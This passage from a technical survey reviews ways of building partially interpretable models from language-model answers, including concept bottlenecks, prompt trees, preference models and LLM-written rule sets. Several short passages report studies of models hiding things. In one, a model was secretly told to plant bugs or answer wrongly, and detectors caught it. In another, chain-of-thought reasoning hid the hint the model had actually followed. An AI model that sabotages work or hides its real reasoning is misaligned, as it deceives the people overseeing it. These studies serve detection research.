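A concept bottleneck model predicts only from a small set of named concepts. The first ones, in 2020, classified images using concepts that experts had chosen. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of concepts for text. Each concept is a question with a fixed set of replies that map to +1, −1 or 0. The model starts with no questions. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 reads texts that the current model gets wrong and proposes one more question, which is kept only if it improves performance on a sample of the training data.

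They used about 250 training texts and 250 test texts for most of their 12 datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on the nine classification tasks.

| | Sentiment (average of 3) | Other tasks (average of 6) | Fake news alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text bottleneck model | 89.6 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted with up to 10 examples | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0 | 82.3 | 95.0 |
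| Naive Bayes on word counts | 64.3 | 49.4 | 41.9 |

The model's lead over prompted GPT-4 on sentiment comes entirely from a set of poems, and the human check also found the most flawed questions in that set. A weighted sum may work badly for fake news because the answers depend on each other. For example, whether a claim is true can depend on when somebody made it.

Reading the questions can also reveal a flaw in the data. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model relied partly on questions about only one of the two sentences, which is a known shortcut in that dataset.

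This procedure never revises a question once it has accepted it, and GPT-4 sees only a few errors at a time. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, address both problems with a method called BC-LLM. It repeatedly removes one question and summarises which key phrases in a random half of the data predict what the remaining questions miss. A language model proposes a replacement from that summary, and the other half of the data decides whether to accept it:

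$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\text{held-out labels} \mid \text{new questions})}{p(\text{held-out labels} \mid \text{current questions})}\right\}$$

Both models learn their weights from the first half. If the new question makes the held-out labels more likely, the method always accepts it. If it makes them only 0.3 times as likely, the method accepts it 30% of the time. (In practice the language model proposes several candidates at once, which lengthens the formula.) The run produces many models, and the share that contain a given question indicates how strongly the data support it. Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the procedure converges to the best questions even if the language model's prior is poor.

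The most relevant test of BC-LLM used real clinical notes with outcomes simulated from a linear model over five known questions, on topics such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that used the true questions. This is in effect a surrogate test in which f is known, but f had exactly the same form as g, which a real opaque model won't have.

The other results are less decisive. BC-LLM classified birds within 37 families correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for an image network, but the error ranges overlap widely. In a hospital's model of readmission after heart failure, adding four questions about the notes raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64, but the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.70. However, four clinicians rated the questions more relevant than those from other methods (2.5 out of 3, against at most 2.1).

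### Preferences as weighted qualities

Developers of chatbots often train a preference model, an opaque network that scores responses by how much people would like them. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, replace it with a weighted sum of named qualities. A language model scores each response on 13 of them, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness. With r_c for the standardised score on quality c and λ_c for its weight, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ is

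$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(y_1) - r_c(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. When GPT-3.5 did the scoring, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. So if y₁ is one standard deviation more helpful, one less factual and otherwise equal, the sum is 0.059 and the model gives y₁ a 51% chance.

Go and colleagues compared methods by using each to select the best of 16 responses from a small language model, then having Claude 2 compare the selected response with a random one. On one dataset, Claude 2 judged the selected response better 81.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, 74.2% with Flan-T5, and 58.8% with an ordinary preference model built on the same Flan-T5. On a second dataset, the figures were 67.2%, 58.0% and 56.4%.

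Another of their experiments comes close to testing surrogates for an opaque model. They trained the weighted sum and the ordinary model on labels from an existing preference network, then used each to pick the best response from increasingly large sets. As the sets grew, the weighted sum's scores diverged from the network's later and by less than the ordinary model's did. However, this measures agreement on responses selected to score highly, not on typical ones.

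The weights also depend on which language model does the scoring. With Flan-T5 scoring, the largest weight was 0.420, for a quality named "fail-to-consider-context". This scale apparently runs opposite to its name, since good responses get high scores on it in the paper's examples, which GPT-3.5 scored. The weight therefore probably doesn't mean that people like responses that ignore the context.

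Go and colleagues chose the 13 qualities themselves. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds qualities automatically and reports similar performance with 13 qualities and better performance with more.

### Asking the opaque model about its own answer

If f is a language model, it can answer the questions itself. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) has f answer a problem and then asks it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?". The features are the probabilities f gives to "yes", along with its stated confidence. A linear model then uses them to predict whether the original answer was correct, so it models where f fails rather than what f outputs.

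For GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the best competing method. On programming problems, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.56. A predictor trained on one set of factual questions also worked on another, with an AUC of 0.90. If an API doesn't return probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them, but this lowers the AUC by less than two points.

The same features can reveal tampering. When GPT-4o-mini had a hidden instruction to put bugs in its code, the linear model detected this in every test case, while a predictor that used only the probabilities of the most likely next words detected it in 88%. When the instruction was to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, the linear model did only slightly better than that predictor (93% against 90%).

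Sam and colleagues do not offer the features as explanations, even though the questions are in plain English. For example, the reply to "Are your responses free from bias?" may help predict errors even if it is false, so its weight doesn't show that bias caused them.

### Readable weights, unreadable answers

All of these models are only partially interpretable, because a reader can check the weights but not how the language model arrived at its answers. Researchers usually respond by comparing the answers with human labels. GPT-4's answers in the text bottleneck model matched those of crowd workers an average of 82% of the time for restaurant reviews but 57% for fake news, partly because GPT-4 judged whether claims would survive a fact-check without access to sources. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 sets of yes-or-no questions and found fairly high accuracy on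 average. Accuracy was close to chance on "Is the input about math research?", because the models also answered yes for texts about other quantitative fields.

Newer language models probably answer the questions more accurately. But correct answers can hide f's mistakes, much as Aug-GAM's shared coefficients can. For example, if f reads "denies chest pain" as chest pain, a language model that correctly answers that the patient has no chest pain can hide the error.

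A subtler problem is leakage, where an answer carries information that its question doesn't name. In the simplest case, the question restates the task, as in McInerney and colleagues' example of predicting death with "Is the patient at risk of death?" A surrogate that uses such a question may have high fidelity, but only because a second opaque model agrees with the first. Ludan and colleagues judged 15% of their generated questions to be leaky in this way. By the same standard, "helpfulness" looks suspect in the preference model, since both datasets compare responses by how helpful they are.

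Graded answers can also leak information about the label. Feng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of asking whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would answer 0 for a blue breast, but a language model might answer 0.2, and the difference hints at the species. In CHiLL, linear models using graded answers had an AUC 0.02 to 0.09 higher than those using yes-or-no answers. McInerney and colleagues attribute the gain to the language model's well-calibrated uncertainty, but leakage would produce the same gain.

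*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concept values allow:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy possible from the true concepts},\; 0)$$

If perfect answers would allow at most 80% and the model reaches 86%, Λ is 6 points. One symptom is that correcting a wrong answer by hand can make the prediction worse, because it removes the extra information.

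Low leakage isn't sufficient either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label the predicted concepts contained than the true ones. One of its four image architectures scored 0.002 because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. The other three scored 0.05 to 0.11.

Much of this evidence comes from networks that learn the concepts and the labels together. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) identifies this joint training as a major cause of leakage. A language model that only answers prompts isn't trained this way, so question features should leak less, particularly if the answers are plain yes or no. McInerney and colleagues also recommend questions that a reader can verify in the text. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports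 that image models built on random words still score far above chance, so good performance alone doesn't show that the concepts matter. Fitting the surrogate with irrelevant questions for comparison would be a further check.

Correlated questions make the weights unstable. Suppose we add "Does the patient lack help at home?" to the readmission example, and the answer nearly always matches the one about living alone. The original weight of 0.8 could then become 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.5 and −0.7, with almost no change in the predictions. The −0.7 suggests that a lack of help lowers the risk. Ludan and colleagues found 25% of their generated questions redundant. BC-LLM at least makes the ambiguity visible. In the simulated clinical task, its models contained many variants of the smoking question that could not be distinguished using the data. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data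 Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare items in pairs and combines their stated reasons statistically. It reports matching the accuracy of established methods with fewer and less redundant features, and extends the approach to auditing a language model's own decisions.

Cost limits how widely researchers can test these models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the text bottleneck model's small datasets to its repeated GPT-4 calls for each text. *ClinStructor* (2025) extracts all its features from clinical notes in a single step, and Bhan, Choho and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, label concepts with a small language model. Benara and colleagues trained one small network to answer all 674 of their questions at once. It gave the same answer as the original 88.5% of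 the time, and the average correlation with the brain scans barely changed (0.111 against 0.114). Errors in single answers mostly averaged out because each prediction drew on many questions and many snippets of text, but a surrogate with four questions has too few for errors to average out this way.

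## Chains and trees of prompts as partially interpretable models

A linear model on question features uses the answer to every question for every input. In a prompt chain, an earlier answer can determine which question comes next. A reader therefore also sees the order of the questions and how the answers lead to the output, though each answer still comes from an opaque model.

### Tree Prompting

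The simplest example is a decision tree with a prompt at each node. Morris, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tree Prompting*, build one in four steps:

1. Assemble a pool of prompts. In the standard version, each prompt is a few labelled examples drawn at random from the training data, followed by the text to classify.
2. Run the prompts on the training texts and convert each reply into a yes-or-no feature, for instance by checking whether the language model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative".
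3. Fit an ordinary decision tree to these features with CART.
4. To classify a new text, run the prompt at the root, follow the branch for its answer, run the prompt there, and continue until a leaf gives the class.

A full tree of depth 6 has 63 prompts, but any one text needs only six of them.

Suppose a bank's opaque model f marks customers' messages as urgent or routine, and the pool contains three written questions. The table shows a language model's answers for eight messages (all invented).

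| Message | Has the bank resolved the problem? | Did the customer lose money? | Does the customer mention a regulator? | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | urgent |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | urgent |
| 3 | no | yes | no | urgent |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | routine |
| 5 | no | no | yes | urgent |
| 6 | yes | no | no | routine |
| 7 | no | no | no | routine |
| 8 | yes | no | no | routine |

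CART chooses the split that leaves the lowest Gini impurity. The resolution question leaves 0.20, the regulator question 0.33 and the money question 0.38, so the resolution question goes at the root. All three resolved messages are routine, so that branch ends. For the other five messages, the money question leaves 0.20 and the regulator question 0.27, so the money question comes next. The regulator question then separates the last two messages.

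Suppose a new message says, "My card has been blocked for a week. Nothing is missing, but I have written to the ombudsman." The language model answers that the bank has not resolved the problem, so the program runs the question about money. The answer is no, so it runs the question about a regulator. The answer is yes, which leads to the leaf labelled "urgent". This took three calls, but a message about a resolved problem takes one. The eight training messages take an average of 1.9 calls.

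Morris and colleagues fitted their trees to true labels instead of another model's outputs. They used 13 text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets, and language models that are very small by current standards. No method could use more than 40 calls per text. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J (6B) | Llama-2 (7B) |
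|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with examples | 45.6 | 51.4 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| The most accurate prompts combined, 40 calls | 57.8 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| Prompts combined by boosting, 40 calls | 62.9 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| One tree | 66.7 | 77.6 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Average calls for one tree | 8.8 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Ensemble of trees, 32 to 36 calls | 68.3 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

A single tree did better than both ways of combining prompts, using about a fifth as many calls. However, much of its lead over boosting comes from one dataset with 14 classes, where boosting scored 22.3% with GPT-J and the tree scored 97.5%. Without that dataset, the tree's lead with GPT-J shrinks from 6.8 points to about 1.

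Fine-tuning was still more accurate on average. On the 11 datasets with results for both, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large averaged 81.9% accuracy and a single tree using the same model averaged 76.3%. The tree was more accurate on three of the 11 and the ensemble of trees on five. On the tweets, which have six classes, the tree scored 46.4% and the fine-tuned model 81.9%.

These figures are for the standard version, which is hard to read because each node contains a few random examples instead of a question. Morris and colleagues also tried prompts written by people, along with paraphrases by GPT-3.5. In one such tree, the root contains a question about whether the emotion in a tweet is love, and later nodes contain questions about other emotions, such as anger. Written instructions were generally more accurate than random examples as well as easier to read, but somebody has to write new ones for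 each dataset. The ensembles gain one or two points but lose most of the readability, since 100 small trees contribute to each prediction.

### Learning the instructions along with the tree

If the pool lacks a useful question, CART can't add it. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, have a language model write the instructions while the tree grows. They call the results LLM-based Symbolic Programs. A program α can take three forms:

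$$\alpha ::= x \;\mid\; \text{LLM}(x, s) \;\mid\; \text{switch}\big(\{\alpha = y_i : \alpha_i\}_{i=1}^{k}\big)$$

A program can be the input x, a language-model call on x with a written instruction s, or a switch. A switch runs one program and, if the result is class yᵢ, passes x to program αᵢ.

Learning starts with a single call that has no instruction. A language model reads labelled examples and summarises the rules that seem to separate the classes, and this summary becomes the instruction. The algorithm runs the call on the training data and groups the examples by predicted class. It then gives the group with the most errors a new call, whose instruction comes only from that group's examples. For example, the first call might classify creatures by colour and label all the red ones "A". If many of these are really "B", a second call learns from the red creatures alone and may find that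 only the Bs have horns. The search keeps several candidate programs at once, and most finished programs need at most three calls per input.

Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that a language model could not solve from prior knowledge. For some, they used meaningless symbols labelled by a known decision tree. For others, they used pictures of creatures from Palworld, a video game released after most of the language models available at the time had been trained. They also used written descriptions of similar-looking birds.

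On the text tasks with GPT-3.5, the programs averaged 77.3%, compared with 72.4% for the best of four methods that optimise a single prompt. On the hardest symbol task, they reached 89.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best competitor. The symbol tasks are in effect surrogate tests with a known f, but that f was a decision tree, which suits a tree-shaped program.

The image results depended heavily on which model wrote the rules. When Gemini both wrote and applied them, the programs were 84.8% accurate, about the same as the 84.3% for ProtoTree, an older method whose nodes compare patches of the image. When GPT-4V wrote the rules and Gemini applied them, accuracy rose to 95.7%. People who followed these rules by hand classified 90.4% of the creatures correctly, compared with 72.7% for people using ProtoTree's patches. The programs are partially interpretable in the sense used here because every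 prediction needs calls to an opaque model, though Wang and colleagues describe them as fully interpretable.

*ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree; Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), a successor, goes back to yes-or-no questions. Every node starts with a neutral question: does this example belong to the positive class? The language model isn't told what the classes are, so its first answers are close to arbitrary. It then compares the texts it got right with those it got wrong on each branch, describes the differences, and rewrites the question. After 10 or 20 rewrites, the algorithm keeps the version with the lowest Gini impurity. The neutral start is meant to make the questions come from the data, but it probably limits the influence of prior knowledge only partly, since a language model that reads descriptions of patients coughing blood can guess that the topic is tuberculosis.

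The table compares the more accurate ACT setting for each dataset with three alternatives. The first three columns are averages over four small language models. RuleFit learns if-then rules about word frequencies without calling a language model.

| | ACT | One optimised prompt (TextGrad) | One prompt with selected examples (DSPy) | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 72.8 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
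| Spam | 99.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 96.8 |
| Bank customers leaving | 65.2 | 53.4 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| Film reviews | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 75.2 |

ACT was far better than RuleFit on film reviews, where meaning depends on context. RuleFit was more accurate on two of the five tasks, but ACT beat it on all five when using GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest of the four language models. A reader can check RuleFit's calculations without trusting a language model, though Grari and colleagues argue that ACT's questions are easier to understand than RuleFit's thresholds on word frequencies. On the tuberculosis task, ACT's depth-4 trees used about three questions per patient, averaging around 80 characters each.

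### Proposing a description and then testing it

Other chains use a language model to write a description of the data and a separate step to check it. With iPrompt, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, look for a sentence that explains how inputs relate to outputs. Given examples such as "2 5 → 7", the language model proposes several descriptions. The algorithm then uses each description s as a prompt and scores it by the probability that the model gives to the data:

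$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\,(x_i, y_i \mid s)$$

The prompt "Combine the numbers" might score fairly well and "Return the output" badly. iPrompt keeps the best few prompts, cuts each off at a random point ("Combine the …") and has the model write new endings. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. Tree Prompting can use iPrompt to write a new question for each node.

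Singh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J on tasks with known descriptions. The top description contained a correct keyword for 60% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 3% when GPT-J proposed descriptions without the scoring loop. On two collections of language tasks, the figures were 37% and 28% with the loop and 1% for both without it.

The score measures how useful a sentence is as a prompt, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. A correct description won't score well if the language model can't use it to do the task. Other prompts can also work better than the correct description. When Singh and colleagues gave the arithmetic prompts to another model, OPT, accuracy was 12.7% with the correct descriptions and 19.3% with iPrompt's.

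Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, instead check a description against individual texts. Their system, D5, takes two collections of text, A and B, and a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. GPT-3 reads samples and proposes 60 statements, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A smaller model then judges whether each statement h is true of each text x. Writing T(h, x) for that judgement, the validity of h is

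$$V(h) = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in A} T(h, x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in B} T(h, x)$$

If 40% of patients on drug A mention paranoia and 15% of those on drug B do, V is 0.25. D5 keeps a statement only if a statistical test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On 300 artificial problems with known answers, the check raised accuracy from 8% to 27% with GPT-4 as the proposer. Most answers were still wrong by the strict standard used, which required the same meaning as the known answer. An earlier version of the approach scored higher on an easier test. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the output was similar to a human description on 54 real classification tasks. One version of GPT-3 scored 7% without fine-tuning or checking and 61% with both, and a larger version reached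 76%.

One could apply D5 to an opaque model f by letting A be the messages that f marks as urgent and B the rest. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the inputs that only one model got right with those that only the other got right, and found that informal language was more common in one group. A finding like this describes a tendency and doesn't predict individual outputs, though it could become a question in a tree. The feature it describes may also only be correlated with whatever the models respond to.

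In self-verification, one language model both proposes a statement and checks it, so it may overrate its own statements. D5's checker already gave higher estimates of V than human raters did for all five discoveries shown in detail (0.38 against 0.16 in one case). In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues then trained a model to propose statements that the same model rated highly. The model's average rating rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the human rating rose only from 0.07 to 0.10, so human raters confirmed little of the apparent improvement.

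Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, which describes how a modified language model differs from the original. One language model reads 20 pairs of responses and proposes a description of the difference. Another receives the description and a new response, without a label showing which version produced it, and scores which version the response fits better. A description passes only if these scores separate the two versions after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

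They first tested this by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. Nearly every description passed (34.6 of 35 on average), but only about 65% identified the persona. Those that missed it still separated the two copies well (AUC 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that found it). Passing the test therefore shows that a description helps tell the models apart, but not that it names the cause. Pope and colleagues make the same point about their results.

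The method found side effects that a standard benchmark missed. After an edit changed ten facts in a Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania, the model tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated topics. The method also identified no differences when there was little to find. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions based on personality questions passed.

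### How a prompt tree differs from written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting also produces readable steps. The language model writes out its reasoning and then its answer in one piece of text, but the answer is not guaranteed to follow from the steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's chain of thought often doesn't show how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In other cases, a model made an arithmetic mistake in one step and used the correct number in a later step without mentioning the change. Some researchers think the hint experiments overstate the problem. Barez and colleagues estimate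 that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought rely on it to explain how a model works.

In a prompt tree, the program determines the output from the language model's answers alone. Given "no, no, yes", it returns the label of the leaf those answers lead to, whatever else the language model may have computed. We therefore know without an experiment that the customer's message would have been labelled routine if the last answer had been "no".

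The guarantee applies to the answers, not to the reasons for them. Each call in the tree reads the whole message, so the mention of an ombudsman might influence the answer about money, which is the same leakage that affects question features. The guarantee no longer holds if a final language-model call reads the earlier answers and writes a conclusion.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a chain of prompts in which the language model splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a separate call that doesn't include the original question, and then combines the answers. They compared this method with chain-of-thought on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

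| | Chain-of-thought | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes after mistakes are inserted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the prompt contains a misleading cue | 11.3 points | 3.6 points |

Separate calls made the final answer depend much more on the visible steps but lowered accuracy by about four points. Even so, inserting mistakes left the answer unchanged in two-thirds of cases. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered. In other cases, the final call may not have used the earlier answers, since nothing forces it to.

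### Can a reader trace an error to one step?

A common argument for prompt chains is that a reader can find the step that went wrong, and this is true in the following example. A customer writes, "You refunded one payment, but the other £200 is still missing." The language model answers "yes" when asked whether the bank has resolved the problem, so the tree returns "routine" after one call. A reader can spot the wrong answer, change it to "no" and run the question about money, which the program had skipped. The answer to that question is "yes", so the output becomes "urgent".

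It also shows how much depends on the first few questions. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the answers on a path of three questions are right 86% of the time, but on a path of 16 only 44%. Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Visual Classification*, found large losses of this kind with images. A language model wrote the trees and a person corrected them, without fitting them to data. GPT-4o identified traffic signs correctly 66.0% of the time when asked directly and 50.1% with a tree up to 16 levels deep. For handwritten digits, the figures were 91.5% and 34.6%. Direct prompting was also better for the other two models and on the other two datasets.

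Some of these errors occurred even though every call returned a correct answer. In the tree for traffic signs, the question "Pedestrian?" came before "Pedestrian with child?", so a correct "yes" to the earlier question sent every sign showing a pedestrian with a child to the wrong leaf. Checking the answers one by one would not reveal this mistake, because it was in the order of the questions.

For systems in which language models pass free text to each other, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. This definition assumes that such a step exists. Even when it does, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that finding it is often subtle and takes people considerable effort. A yes-or-no tree is easier to check because the path is short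 and each answer is a single word.

Fitting the tree to data creates a different difficulty, because CART uses the language model's answers, including its consistent mistakes. If the model always answers that a customer lost money when they only dispute a fee, and f marks such messages as urgent, the tree will learn the right output from the wrong answer. The split then separates messages about lost money or disputed fees from all others, although the question is only about lost money. A reader who corrects the answer may therefore make the prediction worse.

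When the tree is a surrogate, an error is a disagreement with f, which can happen even if every answer on the path is true. For example, f might mark the message about the £200 as routine because of the word "refunded". The tree would still return "urgent" after two correct answers, because it has no question about that word.

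## Language models that write the tree, the rules or the program

A prompt tree calls a language model for every new input. A language model can instead write a whole decision tree, rule set or short program in advance, which then makes predictions without calling the language model again. The finished model is fully interpretable, but readers can't tell from it whether a threshold came from data or from the language model's prior knowledge.

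### Trees written from feature names alone

In the extreme case, the language model sees no data at all. Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, used a prompt with these parts:

- a request for a decision tree of a given maximum depth that uses the most important features
- an example, consisting of four measurements of iris flowers and a finished tree that identifies the species with two splits
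- the outcome that the new tree should predict
- the names of the new features, with units or possible categories in brackets

The language model continues the text with a tree in the same format, then rewrites the tree as a Python function in response to a second prompt. For the bank's loans, the tree might start with a split at a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. That number would come from text about lending in the language model's training data, not from the bank's customer data.

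Knauer and colleagues tested four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 15 small datasets. They chose the 13 public ones partly because the feature names were informative and a shallow tree could fit the data. The other two were private medical datasets. The table shows median F1 scores (1 is perfect). The first row gives the range across the four language models. The trees in the first two rows had at most two levels of splits.

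| | Public, with signs that a language model knew the data (10) | Public, without clear signs (3) | Private (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees from feature names | 0.49–0.62 | 0.52–0.80 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Trees fitted to the data | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| TabPFN | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The fitted trees were better on average, by 0.15 to 0.22 depending on the language model. Trees written from feature names were clearly better on 27% of the datasets, including both private datasets, which the language models can't have memorised. But for knee injuries, only GPT-4o's tree was better than the fitted one (0.66 against 0.49), and somebody without data wouldn't know which of the four trees to pick.

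Some trees failed badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tree for identifying US politicians' party from their votes scored 0.11, while the fitted tree scored 0.94. With two parties, 0.11 is far worse than guessing, so the tree probably had the parties swapped. A few labelled examples would have revealed this.

### Estimated probabilities instead of counts

Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, keep more of the usual tree algorithm. CART counts how many training cases of each class fall on either side of a split. Here GPT-4o mini estimates those proportions instead:

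1. For each feature, the language model proposes a split, such as glucose above 140.
2. It estimates the probability of each class on both sides, given the splits already made higher up.
3. The program calculates the Gini impurity of each side, G₁ and G₂, and chooses the feature with the lowest combined value.
4. It repeats this on each side until one class has a probability of 0.9 or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

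CART combines the two impurities by weighting each side by its number of cases. Without data there are no numbers of cases, so Carrasco and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

$$G = \frac{2\,G_1 G_2}{G_1 + G_2}, \qquad G_j = 1 - \sum_i p_{ij}^2$$

where p_{ij} is the estimated probability of class i on side j. They chose it to penalise unbalanced splits, but it seems to do the opposite. Suppose the language model estimates that 90% of patients with high glucose have diabetes and 10% of the others. Both impurities are 0.18, and so is their harmonic mean. Suppose it also estimates 98% for patients with very high insulin and 50% for the others. The impurities are 0.04 and 0.50, with a harmonic mean of only 0.07. The algorithm would choose insulin, although that split leaves one side no better than a coin toss and may apply to very few patients.

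In early versions, the probabilities were so overconfident that the algorithm often stopped after a single node, until Carrasco and colleagues added instructions against overconfidence to the prompt.

The table shows percent accuracy for trees with a maximum depth of 7. All five tasks have two classes.

| | Diabetes | Loan repayment | Sunny or rainy | Liver damage | Approval of Chile's president |
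|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 74 | 56 | 50 | 83 | 41 |
| Fitted to 4 examples | 66 | 56 | 53 | 88 | 69 |
| Fitted to 32 examples | 62 | 60 | 84 | 88 | 64 |
| Fitted to all training data | 73 | 71 | 94 | 92 | 71 |

The tree that the language model wrote without data matched the fully fitted one only for diabetes, where textbook thresholds for glucose and age work well. On liver damage, it was more useful than you would expect from its accuracy, because the trees fitted to a few examples seem to have classified everyone as healthy. On the presidential poll, which is more recent than the language model's training data, the model's assumptions about who supports the president led to predictions that were worse than random guessing.

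Neither method can use labelled examples. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) has a language model supply rules from prior knowledge, then uses a few labelled examples to arrange the rules into a tree.

### The prior-only surrogate

If someone presents a tree of this kind as an explanation of an opaque model f, the tree is a prior-only surrogate, meaning a surrogate that a language model writes from feature names alone, without data or queries. It contains no information about f beyond the names of its inputs and output. It may still agree with f on many cases if f learned the patterns people would expect.

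A prior-only surrogate is therefore a useful baseline. If a surrogate built from f's outputs doesn't match f any better, the queries to f added nothing. Knauer and colleagues likewise propose their trees as a baseline that prediction methods that learn from data should have to beat.

For diabetes, the tree built without data was wrong on 26% of patients and the fitted tree on 27%. By the bounds given earlier, the two trees could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 53% of patients.

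### CLIPPER: one rule at a time

CLIPPER combines a language model's knowledge with data. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built it from SLIPPER, a 1999 algorithm that learns a weighted rule set by boosting. Boosting adds simple rules one after another, each aimed at the examples that the earlier ones handle badly. SLIPPER finds each rule by a greedy search over conditions. CLIPPER replaces that search with a language model and keeps nearly everything else:

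1. Start with a default score that favours the more common class. Weight the training examples so that the two classes have the same total weight.
2. Draw up to 100 examples at random, with heavier examples more likely to be drawn.
3. Show them to the language model in a table with their labels and weights. Ask for one rule, written as a Python function, that picks out a cluster of positive examples.
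4. Run the rule on all the training examples. Let p be the total weight of the positive examples it covers, and q that of the negative ones.
5. Accept the rule if √p − √q is larger than a rule covering everyone could achieve for either class. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default score.
6. Reduce the weight of the examples that an accepted rule gets right and increase the weight of those it gets wrong.
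7. Return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

With n training examples, an accepted rule gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p + \varepsilon}{q + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{2n}$$

The ε prevents division by zero when a rule covers no negative examples. Suppose a bank has 250 past loans, of which 20% ended in default, so ε is 0.002 and the default score is −0.69. The language model proposes "more than two missed payments and debt above 45% of income". This rule covers defaulters with a total weight of 0.20 and other borrowers with a total weight of 0.03 (all numbers invented). Its weight is

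$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.202}{0.032} = 0.92$$

An applicant covered by this rule alone scores −0.69 + 0.92 = 0.23, which is positive, so the model predicts default. An applicant covered by no rule scores −0.69, so the model predicts repayment.

For step 6, the program multiplies the weight of the covered defaulters by e^(−0.92), about 0.40, and that of the other covered borrowers by e^(0.92), about 2.51. The totals become 0.080 and 0.075, which are nearly equal, so proposing the same rule again would gain almost nothing.

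The same thing happened in a real run that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. In the first round, the language model tried a rule for married people with a bachelor's degree who work at least 40 hours a week. The rule covered positive examples with a weight of 0.141 and negative examples with a weight of 0.021. Adding a minimum age of 30 cut the negative weight to 0.016 without losing any positive weight, and CLIPPER accepted that version. After CLIPPER accepted another rule, the original conditions covered a positive weight of 0.045 and a negative weight of 0.057, and the language model switched to a rule about managers.

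### Accuracy on tables and text

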